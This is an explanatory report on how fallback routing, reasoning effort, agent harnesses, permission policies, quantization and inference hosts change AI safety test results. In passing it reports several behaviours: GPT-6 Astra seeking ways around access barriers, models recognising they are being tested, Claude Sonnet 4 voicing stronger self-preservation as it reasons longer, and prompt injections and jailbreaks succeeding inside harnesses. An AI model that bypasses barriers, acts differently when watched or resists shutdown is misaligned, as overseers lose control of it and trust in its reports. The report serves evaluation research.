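*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the outcome of a flagged prompt to Fable depended on how testers accessed the model. In Anthropic's apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed them to Fable. The API returned a refusal, which testers could either count as a failure or follow up by having Opus 4.8 try the question.

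Testers scored fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, included them in its scores. Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, and the combination came first overall. Vals AI published one set of scores that included fallback answers and another that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable came second with 93.18% when fallback answers were included, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its average across the whole Vals index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the blocks were concentrated in a few fields.

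Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable did alone. Fable passed 22.8% of them, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus had taken over, the pass rate was 17.6%. Counting only the tasks Fable did alone gives the clearest view of its ability, but it leaves out the tasks that the classifiers flagged, which may be harder or easier than the rest. ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic's retention rule would have required keeping the secret questions for 30 days.

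These tests measured capability. On a safety benchmark, where refusals usually count as successes, the API could get a perfect score on a set of cyber requests by refusing them all, while the app's score would depend on how Opus 4.8 answered them, even though both products are called Fable 5. Anyone who publishes a safety score for such a system needs to state whether fallback was on and how many answers came from each model.

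Testers can only report a switch they can detect. Anthropic originally planned to reduce the quality of Fable's answers, without telling the user, on requests that seemed aimed at developing rival language models. After strong criticism, the company changed this to a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI. Under the original plan, a tester could have mistaken the deliberate reduction for a limit of the model.

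### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards several times. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Help Net Security reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 later found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity.

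Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so if the two figures can be combined, biology fallbacks have fallen by about 91% since June. Many of the blocks that no longer happen were surely mistakes like the one about protein. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the fall in blocks is not evidence for that. Blocks would fall if the classifiers had become more accurate, but also if they had started to miss harmful requests or if Anthropic had decided to allow more.

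One way to check is to have experts grade a sample of the requests that the old safeguards blocked and the new ones allow. This can find obvious mistakes but may miss a substantial loss of protection. In the earlier example, with 99 harmful requests among 10,098 blocks, cutting blocks by 55% would let through about 5,550 more requests. If experts graded 1,000 of these and found none harmful, the rule of three would still allow a harmful share of up to 0.3%. That is about 17 requests, or a sixth of the harmful requests that the old safeguards blocked.

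Running a large set of known harmful requests through both versions would give a more precise answer. Fable 5.1 already catches everything in Anthropic's fixed cyber collection, so the set would need harder cases, including disguised requests and jobs split into innocent-looking parts. Giving the automated attacker the same tasks and the same 400 calls against each version would also show whether the new safeguards are easier to get around.

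## Reasoning effort, working time and agent software

A provider can change how a model behaves without altering its weights by giving it more computation, more time, more tools or different rules about when to ask permission.

A language model writes its output in pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. At high reasoning effort, its answer therefore follows a long stretch of its own reasoning, which may include a reminder of a safety rule or an excuse for ignoring one. An agent that works for hours also accumulates web pages, error messages and the results of its earlier actions in its input. Tools increase the potential harm, because an agent can make a payment that a chat model could only describe. Permission rules affect whether the agent pays immediately or asks first.

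OpenAI's dots combine all of these changes. OpenAI launched these always-on agents on 29 September 2026, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, the model they run on. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email and Slack, and often delegates to subagents. A new time budget setting guides how long it works. OpenAI reran selected behaviour tests with different time budgets, compared the dots and Codex harnesses, and wrote new tests for long-running work.

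### More reasoning

Early research suggested that more reasoning makes models safer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported promising signs that extra computation at run time helps models resist attacks, and proposed using more of it when the stakes are high. The paper covered only a limited set of tasks.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether longer reasoning makes open models more robust, varying its length from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%. The prompts in this test explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions, so longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply a clear rule. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused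 about 70% of them at every length. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four open models with thinking on and off, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. The usual outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more, including with harmful requests. It made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse more, including harmless requests. Thinking did not make any of the four better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

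The models seem to have settled on an outcome early. Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome fairly well from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, and it rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. If models do settle this early, much of their later reasoning has little chance to correct a bad decision.

The strongest recent evidence that reasoning helps also comes from an OpenAI model. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that raising GPT-oss-120b from low to high effort increased its rate of safe responses to requests whose harmful purpose was unstated. The rate rose from 72% to 92% for short inputs, and from 12% to 63% for very long ones. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow its policies by reasoning about them, which may be why both of its open models became more cautious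 at higher effort. The test did not measure over-refusal, which could account for some of the larger model's gain, as it did for the smaller model.

More reasoning can affect behaviour other than refusal. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger inclination towards self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The paper called for tests across the full range of reasoning lengths a model may use in deployment.

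OpenAI reports many of Astra's behaviour results at maximum effort. These studies give no reason to treat that setting as the worst or best case for every model. Differences between models can also depend on effort. Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so a comparison at maximum effort alone would have understated the improvement.

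Testing at maximum effort may also give results that are too favourable, if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" setting and 50.6% at "max". Running a behaviour test at the lowest and highest settings on sale, and publishing both scores, would at least show whether effort affects the results.

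### More time

To test time budgets, OpenAI gave Astra a deadline and tools for checking a clock and waiting. The clock was simulated, so a test could cover a year of simulated time without taking a year to run.

| Failures by GPT-6 Astra | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year | Maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 17.4% |
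| Did not admit that its search tool was unavailable | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

In the first test, the model has just met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, while doing office work. It fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier forbids. The failure rate barely varied with the time budget, and OpenAI concludes that time has no meaningful effect on this behaviour. In the Auto-review test, Astra completed no prohibited actions at any of the four budgets. An automatic grader flagged one attempt in that test and one in the hacking test with a forbidden target, both with the four-hour budget. Human reviewers who checked the records judged both to be false alarms.

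The one-year result is the least informative. OpenAI notes that this setting is less like what Astra saw in training, and that Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks. It may have tried to get around fewer warnings because it was doing less work. Astra was also only told that a year was available, which differs from having worked for a year. A dot that had worked that long would have months of messages, expired permissions and half-finished jobs to deal with, whereas each run of the warnings test starts just after the barrier appears.

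The search figures are less reassuring, because the failure rate was higher at every time budget than at maximum effort. But the rates are low, and distinguishing 1.6% from 3.0% with the usual 80% statistical power would take about 1,800 runs per setting. All the rates are far below the 77.8% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's first figure for Astra on the warnings test, 19% at maximum effort, came from a slightly different version of the test, so it is not directly comparable with these rates.

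### Different software around the same model

A harness can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody attempts a jailbreak. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first without a harness and then inside five published harnesses for scientific work. They sent each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer gave harmful help.

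On its own, GPT-5.2 failed on one of the 50 requests (2%). Its failure rate in the five harnesses was 2% in STELLA, 4% in CACTUS, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. Testing GPT-5.2 in STELLA would therefore not have revealed its high failure rate in DrugAgent.

Newer models did better on plain requests. DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the five harnesses raised it for GPT-6 Luna. But attackers who adapted to the model's answers still succeeded more often against GPT-6 Luna inside every harness than outside. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They relied on GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, and no chemists checked whether the advice was correct.

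A harness can also change which model looks safest. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put hidden malicious instructions into 128 simulated office and computing tasks. It ran four models three times per task in each of three general-purpose harnesses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
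| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in the Nanobot harness, but in OpenClaw it was much less safe than MiniMax M3 and only as safe as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No harness was best for every model.

Some of the low rates may be partly due to unfinished tasks, because an agent that stops early may never carry out the attacker's instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the user's task in 80.0% of runs in Nanobot, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw. GLM-5.2's improvement is harder to explain this way, because the model still completed 92.9% of tasks in Nanobot.

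In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 often identified a security risk but failed to stop the attack. It explicitly identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs. A benchmark that counted warnings as safe behavior would have rated this configuration as very safe.

### Rules about asking permission

OpenAI compared Astra in dots and in Codex on simulated office work involving messages, purchases and shared files. It chose cases that were especially likely to go wrong. The rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% in dots and slightly higher in Codex.

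The dots and Codex harnesses also used different confirmation policies, so this does not show that the dots harness is as safe as the Codex harness. A confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when an agent must get the user's approval, for example before it buys something or sends certain messages. OpenAI wrote a new policy for dots, used the default one for Codex, and gave the policy higher priority in the dots harness.

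In an earlier version of the test, adding such a policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, mainly because there was less to correct, though its unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The effect on Astra might be larger in the harder cases that OpenAI chose for dots.

A worse harness and a better policy could therefore cancel out. If the dots harness alone raised a rate of 0.9% to 1.3%, and the new policy then cut it by a third, the rate would be about 0.87% and the two products would look equally safe. Running both policies in both harnesses, at the same priority, would separate the effects. Studies of other agents have the same difficulty. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds (harnesses). Each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the comparison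 measured the combined effect of the scaffold and its prompts.

For someone who uses dots exactly as OpenAI supplies them, the combined effect of the package matters most. The separate effects of its parts matter when one of them changes. For example, a user may tell a dot never to ask permission. OpenAI's human testers tried this and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation, and OpenAI changed the policy and retested selected scenarios. Any results from before that change apply to a slightly different product.

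The message-board test shows how a policy can change behaviour without changing the main score. Astra followed none of the board's improper instructions in either harness. But in the original test it communicated with the apparent agents there in 27% of the runs in which it found the board, while dots never did, probably because the dots policy restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

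### New tests for long-running work

Most of the repeated tests give a model one task in a fresh environment. Dots did well on these, but such tests can't show whether a dot still follows the right limits after several tasks with different limits. OpenAI therefore wrote a test with a first task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task, all in the same environment. The limits often change between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot has to work them out from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

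OpenAI found no severe breaches but did find moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one or editing a shared document without permission. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten.

Some increase is inevitable, because a longer chain has more opportunities for a mistake. If each task carried the same independent risk, the 8.6% rate over seven tasks would imply a risk of about 1.3% per task, which predicts a rate of 14.3% over twelve tasks. The observed rate was 19.7%, which suggests that each task may become riskier as old information and permissions accumulate. But this evidence is weak. If there were 200 runs of each length, for example, chance could easily explain the gap between 14.3% and 19.7%, though probably not the whole rise from 8.6%.

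Even a constant risk per task adds up for an agent that works continuously. At the per-task rates implied by the two results, 47% to 60% of chains of 50 similar tasks would include at least one moderate violation. Ordinary work would probably produce fewer violations, since OpenAI designed the test around shifting limits. More reasoning reduced violations in the twelve-task chains but made little difference in the shorter ones, so reasoning effort may matter more as the work gets longer.

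In another new test, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a single task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes, or 91.8%. With so few episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. Dots passed all 17 cases in which a permission changed explicitly and 28 of the other 32. OpenAI says the limits in the four failures were somewhat ambiguous. More reasoning made little difference here, with pass rates between 92.2% and 93.3%.

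Dots also look for useful work without being asked, so OpenAI sent them misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or improper actions. It saw no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Finally, an agent that reads email all day gives an attacker many chances. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The attacks within a run shared the same dot and history, so the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials than to 16,600. In a second version, the attacker used the dot's responses to refine one email at a time, and all 2,638 attempts failed. The human testers found some weaknesses that remain, but exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, along with very permissive instructions from the user or advanced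 techniques.

### Whether the safeguards still work

A new harness can also affect the safeguards because it changes the text and actions they inspect. OpenAI tested Astra in the dots and Codex harnesses with the same kinds of cybersecurity requests. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming (simulated attacks) in both harnesses. They blocked 87.5% of requests for high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex, the baseline.

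The second pair of figures would fit a test of only 40 requests, with 35 blocked in dots and 34 in Codex. If the test was that small, the difference is a single request, and an unpaired 95% interval would run from about 13 points worse in dots to 18 points better. The check would then probably catch a safeguard that had stopped working in the new harness, but could easily miss a moderate decline.

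Auto-review, the second model that checks risky commands, needed more adaptation. OpenAI added instructions about dots to Auto-review's policy, then replayed 5,000 real requests from employees' dots to see how often it blocked ordinary work. OpenAI also created 30 test cases in each of six categories by altering records of earlier runs so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's approval.

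The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. Dots also had trouble with unclear limits in the chained tasks. If the agent and its reviewer tend to misread the same situations, the reviewer will catch fewer of the agent's mistakes than its average score suggests. Running the reviewer on the violations from the chained-task test would directly measure how many it catches.

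### One agent or several

A harness can also run several copies of a model together. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (7 April 2026) covers a model that xAI offers in single-agent and multi-agent modes, but many of the results are for the single-agent mode only. Lower figures are better in the table.

| Test | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% | 2% |
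| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Answers changed after a misleading hint from the user | 4% | 3% |
| Answers that shifted with the user's stated beliefs | 35% | 38% |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 19% | 26% |
| Malicious agent tasks assisted (AgentHarm) | 30% | No result |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 33% | No result |
| Lies told under pressure (MASK) | 27% | No result |

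xAI also used only the single-agent mode for its automated alignment audit and for its tests of dangerous capability in biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation.

The two modes score similarly on most of the tests they share, but those tests mainly cover chat. The multi-agent mode was noticeably worse at judging its own confidence. It may also be easier to jailbreak, though the rates are too rounded to show by how much. Rates shown as 1% and 2% could be almost equal, or one could be five times the other.

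The missing results concern behaviour that could plausibly change when several agents work together. One agent might catch another's mistake or pass on a malicious instruction. In the single-agent audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. A subagent also has its own instructions, so xAI would need to test whether it is more likely to comply with a harmful request when another agent passes it on.

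Several agents may solve problems that one cannot, so the capability results have the same gap as OpenAI's untested Pro setting. The single agent solved 53% of CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Because this score was no better than those of the leading models, xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. A higher multi-agent score could weaken that argument.

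xAI gives a technical reason for one of the omissions. MASK tests honesty by replacing the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions that each subagent needs. That is a good reason not to run MASK unchanged, but a tester could put the same pressure to lie in the user's message and run that version in both modes.

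## Compressed weights and different hosts

Quantization, unlike harnesses, permission rules and effort settings, changes a model's weights. It stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. Unlike a smaller model trained as a separate product, a quantized model starts as a copy of the original, so people may assume the original's safety results still apply. Anyone who downloads open weights (weights that a developer has published) can quantize them, and so can a company that hosts the model for others.

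### Rounding the weights

A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little extra for decoding.

A simple 4-bit method splits the weights into groups, often of 128. It spaces 16 levels evenly from the smallest weight in each group to the largest, then replaces each weight with the nearest level. The group of five weights below has a range of 0.75. Sixteen levels have 15 gaps, so the levels are 0.05 apart.

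| Original weight | Number of nearest level | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The computer stores each weight's level number, along with the smallest weight and the gap for the whole group. The rounding error is at most half a gap, or 0.025. With 8 bits there would be 256 levels, and the largest possible error would be 17 times smaller. One unusually large weight makes rounding less accurate for its whole group because it widens the gap. If the last weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the gap would double.

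The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. With inputs of 2, 1, 3, 4 and 1, these five weights would give a sum of 0.08 before rounding and −0.05 after. Real sums have thousands of terms whose rounding errors partly cancel, but a total close to zero can still change sign.

Refusals are vulnerable to this because a model often commits to refusing or complying in its first few words. Suppose it gives "Sorry" a probability of 51% and "Sure" 49%, and always picks the likelier word. An error that shifted the ratio between them by 10% would put "Sure" ahead with about 52%, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word. If the probabilities had been 90% and 10%, the same error would not have changed the choice. A small average error can therefore leave most answers intact but flip those where the two options were nearly tied.

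### Where safety fell and where it held

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tests three open models compressed with five methods. Two of the methods, GPTQ and AWQ, produce 4-bit weights and are designed to limit the harm from rounding. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. The other three methods use 8 bits. The researchers sent each version 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, three times each, and another model judged whether the answers were safe. They also ran AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that compares a model's answers with those of an older model.

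| Model | Version | Safe, English | Safe, Korean | Safe, Arabic | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% | 66.8% |
| | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 65.8% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% | 59.5% |
| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 70.7% |
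| | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% | 71.3% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 76.5% |

The GPTQ version of Qwen's share of safe answers fell by 9 points in Arabic and nearly 7 in Korean, a problem that testing only in English would have missed. Models usually have less safety training in languages other than English, so more of their refusals in those languages may be close to the point where the model would comply instead.

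Apart from one failed combination, the 8-bit methods lowered the share of safe answers by at most 5.4 points in any language. Al Hakim and colleagues credit the stability of two of these methods to dynamic quantization, which chooses some of the rounding levels while the model runs. The number of bits may be a better explanation, because the third 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, is not dynamic but was almost as stable on Llama and Qwen.

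Compressing Gemma with SmoothQuant broke the model, which then produced only invalid or irrelevant text. On two other safety tests, the automatic graders still recorded a 100% attack success rate. A tester who read only the scores would have concluded that the model was extremely dangerous, when it was useless.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) looked for differences between types of test. They compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and the other by simpler rounding. Each test had 300 prompts, and another model judged the answers.

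| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handled ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Complied with requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

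The rise in deception with simple 4-bit rounding is probably real, since an unpaired 95% interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 3 to 19. The 4.3-point rise in compliance with harmful requests could be due to chance. However, on 426 harmful requests with a different judge, the 4-bit model complied with 44.1% and the 16-bit model with 35.9%, which makes it more likely that the 4-bit model refuses somewhat less often. Agnihotri and colleagues showed that an attacker can design a prompt that works better on the compressed model than on the original.

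*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on how the number of bits affects safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 10.5% of harmful requests after AWQ compression to 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. A harder test varied the settings that control how the model picks among likely words. Depending on the settings, the uncompressed model gave harmful answers to 18% to 30% of requests, and the 4-bit version to 30% to 42%. Using 8 bits instead of 4 helped little, with rates of 29% to 39%, so 8-bit weights are not reliably safe under attack.

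### Whether capability scores give warning

Capability scores often barely fell, or even rose, when compression made a model less safe. Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly after GPTQ compression, while its safety in Arabic fell. Llama's win rate rose by 5 points after AWQ compression, while its safety fell in all three languages. Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10 after the 4-bit compression that made it much easier to attack.

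Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. In three formats that use roughly 5, 6 and 8 bits per weight, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

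Severe compression can be easier to notice. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 9% of a set of programming problems, down from 41%, so an ordinary capability test would have revealed the damage. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, but some of the answers graded as compliance were nonsense. Agnihotri and colleagues flagged 42% of all its answers as repetitive, so at least a quarter of those graded as compliance were repetitive. Multiple-choice scores changed much less, because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still pick the right option from a list.

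Kadadekar also proposes a quick check that compares how the original and compressed models phrase their refusals. Compressed versions that refused less often than the original tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The check flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline version, and put 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned it on these same versions, so it might miss dangerous ones elsewhere.

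All of these models are small by current standards. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently after compression, but a company that compresses a large model still needs to test the compressed version.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair keeps the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and compresses the rest. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly small changes to it affect the model's performance on safety and fairness examples, then subtract the same measure for general text. In their main tests, they kept the top-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits and compressed the others with AWQ.

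Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by only 30%, compared with 75% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4 bits. Llama still resisted harmful requests in English at that level, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

The measured gains are surprisingly large. Llama gave safe answers in Arabic 89.1% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the original model. Keeping weights unchanged should only preserve the original's behaviour. Rounding the other weights may have made the model more inclined to refuse in general. AlpacaEval scores stayed high, which is evidence against this in English, but the researchers did not test over-refusal in Korean or Arabic. When Chen and colleagues protected safety-critical weights in a similar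 way, Llama-2 returned almost exactly to its original level of safety, as expected.

Chen and colleagues also propose safety patching, a short round of training after compression. They give the same prompts to the original and compressed models, then train the compressed one to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights most important for safety. On Llama-2 with 4-bit weights, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Updating all the weights took 2.1 GPU-hours and reached 1.6%, while updating a fifth of them took 0.5 GPU-hours and left the rate at 13.9%. Patching therefore takes little compute for small models and keeps the memory savings, but it needs answers from the original model or another well-behaved one.

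### The same weights on different software

Two hosts running identical weights can produce different answers because the inference engine, the software that runs the model, affects the results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 such engines. They ran five open models on five popular engines and a reference engine, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. One model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference engine but 61.9% on Ollama, an engine for personal computers. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between engines.

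Much of the gap in mathematics came from hidden default settings in Ollama. It added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words, which hurts calculations that reuse the same numbers. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. A host can correct such defaults once it knows about them.

Other differences come from the arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 added from left to right comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Engines reorder additions to save time, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component within one engine altered the text of 39%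 to 55% of answers.

Most altered answers keep much the same meaning, and few of the changes affect refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), Kadadekar examined batching, in which a host processes several users' requests together. Batching changed 0.51% of safety results, as scored by an automatic grader. After reading the changed answers, Kadadekar judged most of the changes to be grading errors and put the true rate at about 0.16%. In a wider test of 15 models, batching turned compliance into refusal about twice as often as it turned refusal into compliance. Batching therefore seems a much smaller concern than 4-bit compression.

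Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to arithmetic. Li, He and colleagues, whose company routes requests between hosts, found 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025 (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Hosts of the same model differed in speed, error handling and maximum input length. The researchers did not measure safety, but a host that cuts off long inputs could, for example, remove safety instructions from the start of a conversation.

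### Three faults at Anthropic

A company that serves its own model can have similar problems. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and requires them to give equivalent results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, it grew to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud platform the peak was 0.18%. An affected user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

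The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a bug in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. The bug could remove the most likely next word from consideration, but only for some models and batch sizes, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

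Anthropic reported worse answers but no harmful ones. However, a fault that discards the most likely word could turn a refusal into compliance if that word would have started the refusal.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks and safety evaluations, did not catch the faults. The company says that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. A small share of faulty servers is also hard to detect from an average. If 0.8% of requests reached servers that cut the refusal rate from 99% to 49.5%, the overall rate would fall only to 98.6%. A 400-prompt test would send about three prompts to those servers.

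Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing a clean copy of the model before release could not have revealed the routing fault, which was in the live service.

### Checking which model a host serves

Customers can't inspect a host's servers, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. The test statistic is

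D = (average similarity among the host's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sources produce the same range of answers, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. With about 10 answers per prompt, a typical test of this kind detected 77.4% of the changes Gao and colleagues tried. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

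*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The tester typically draws 100 answers from a local copy of the model and checks where the host's answer ranks among them by probability, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. If the models match, the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts. The method can detect a host that secretly serves a 4-bit version of the model.

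Newer methods need less access or allow for legitimate differences between hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers, such as the number each model tends to give when asked for a random one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own sampling settings, system prompts and engines, so comparing a host with a single trusted setup can make these choices look like a different model. Dishonest hosts can also send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If that share is 5%, only about 10 of 200 answers contain evidence of the switch.

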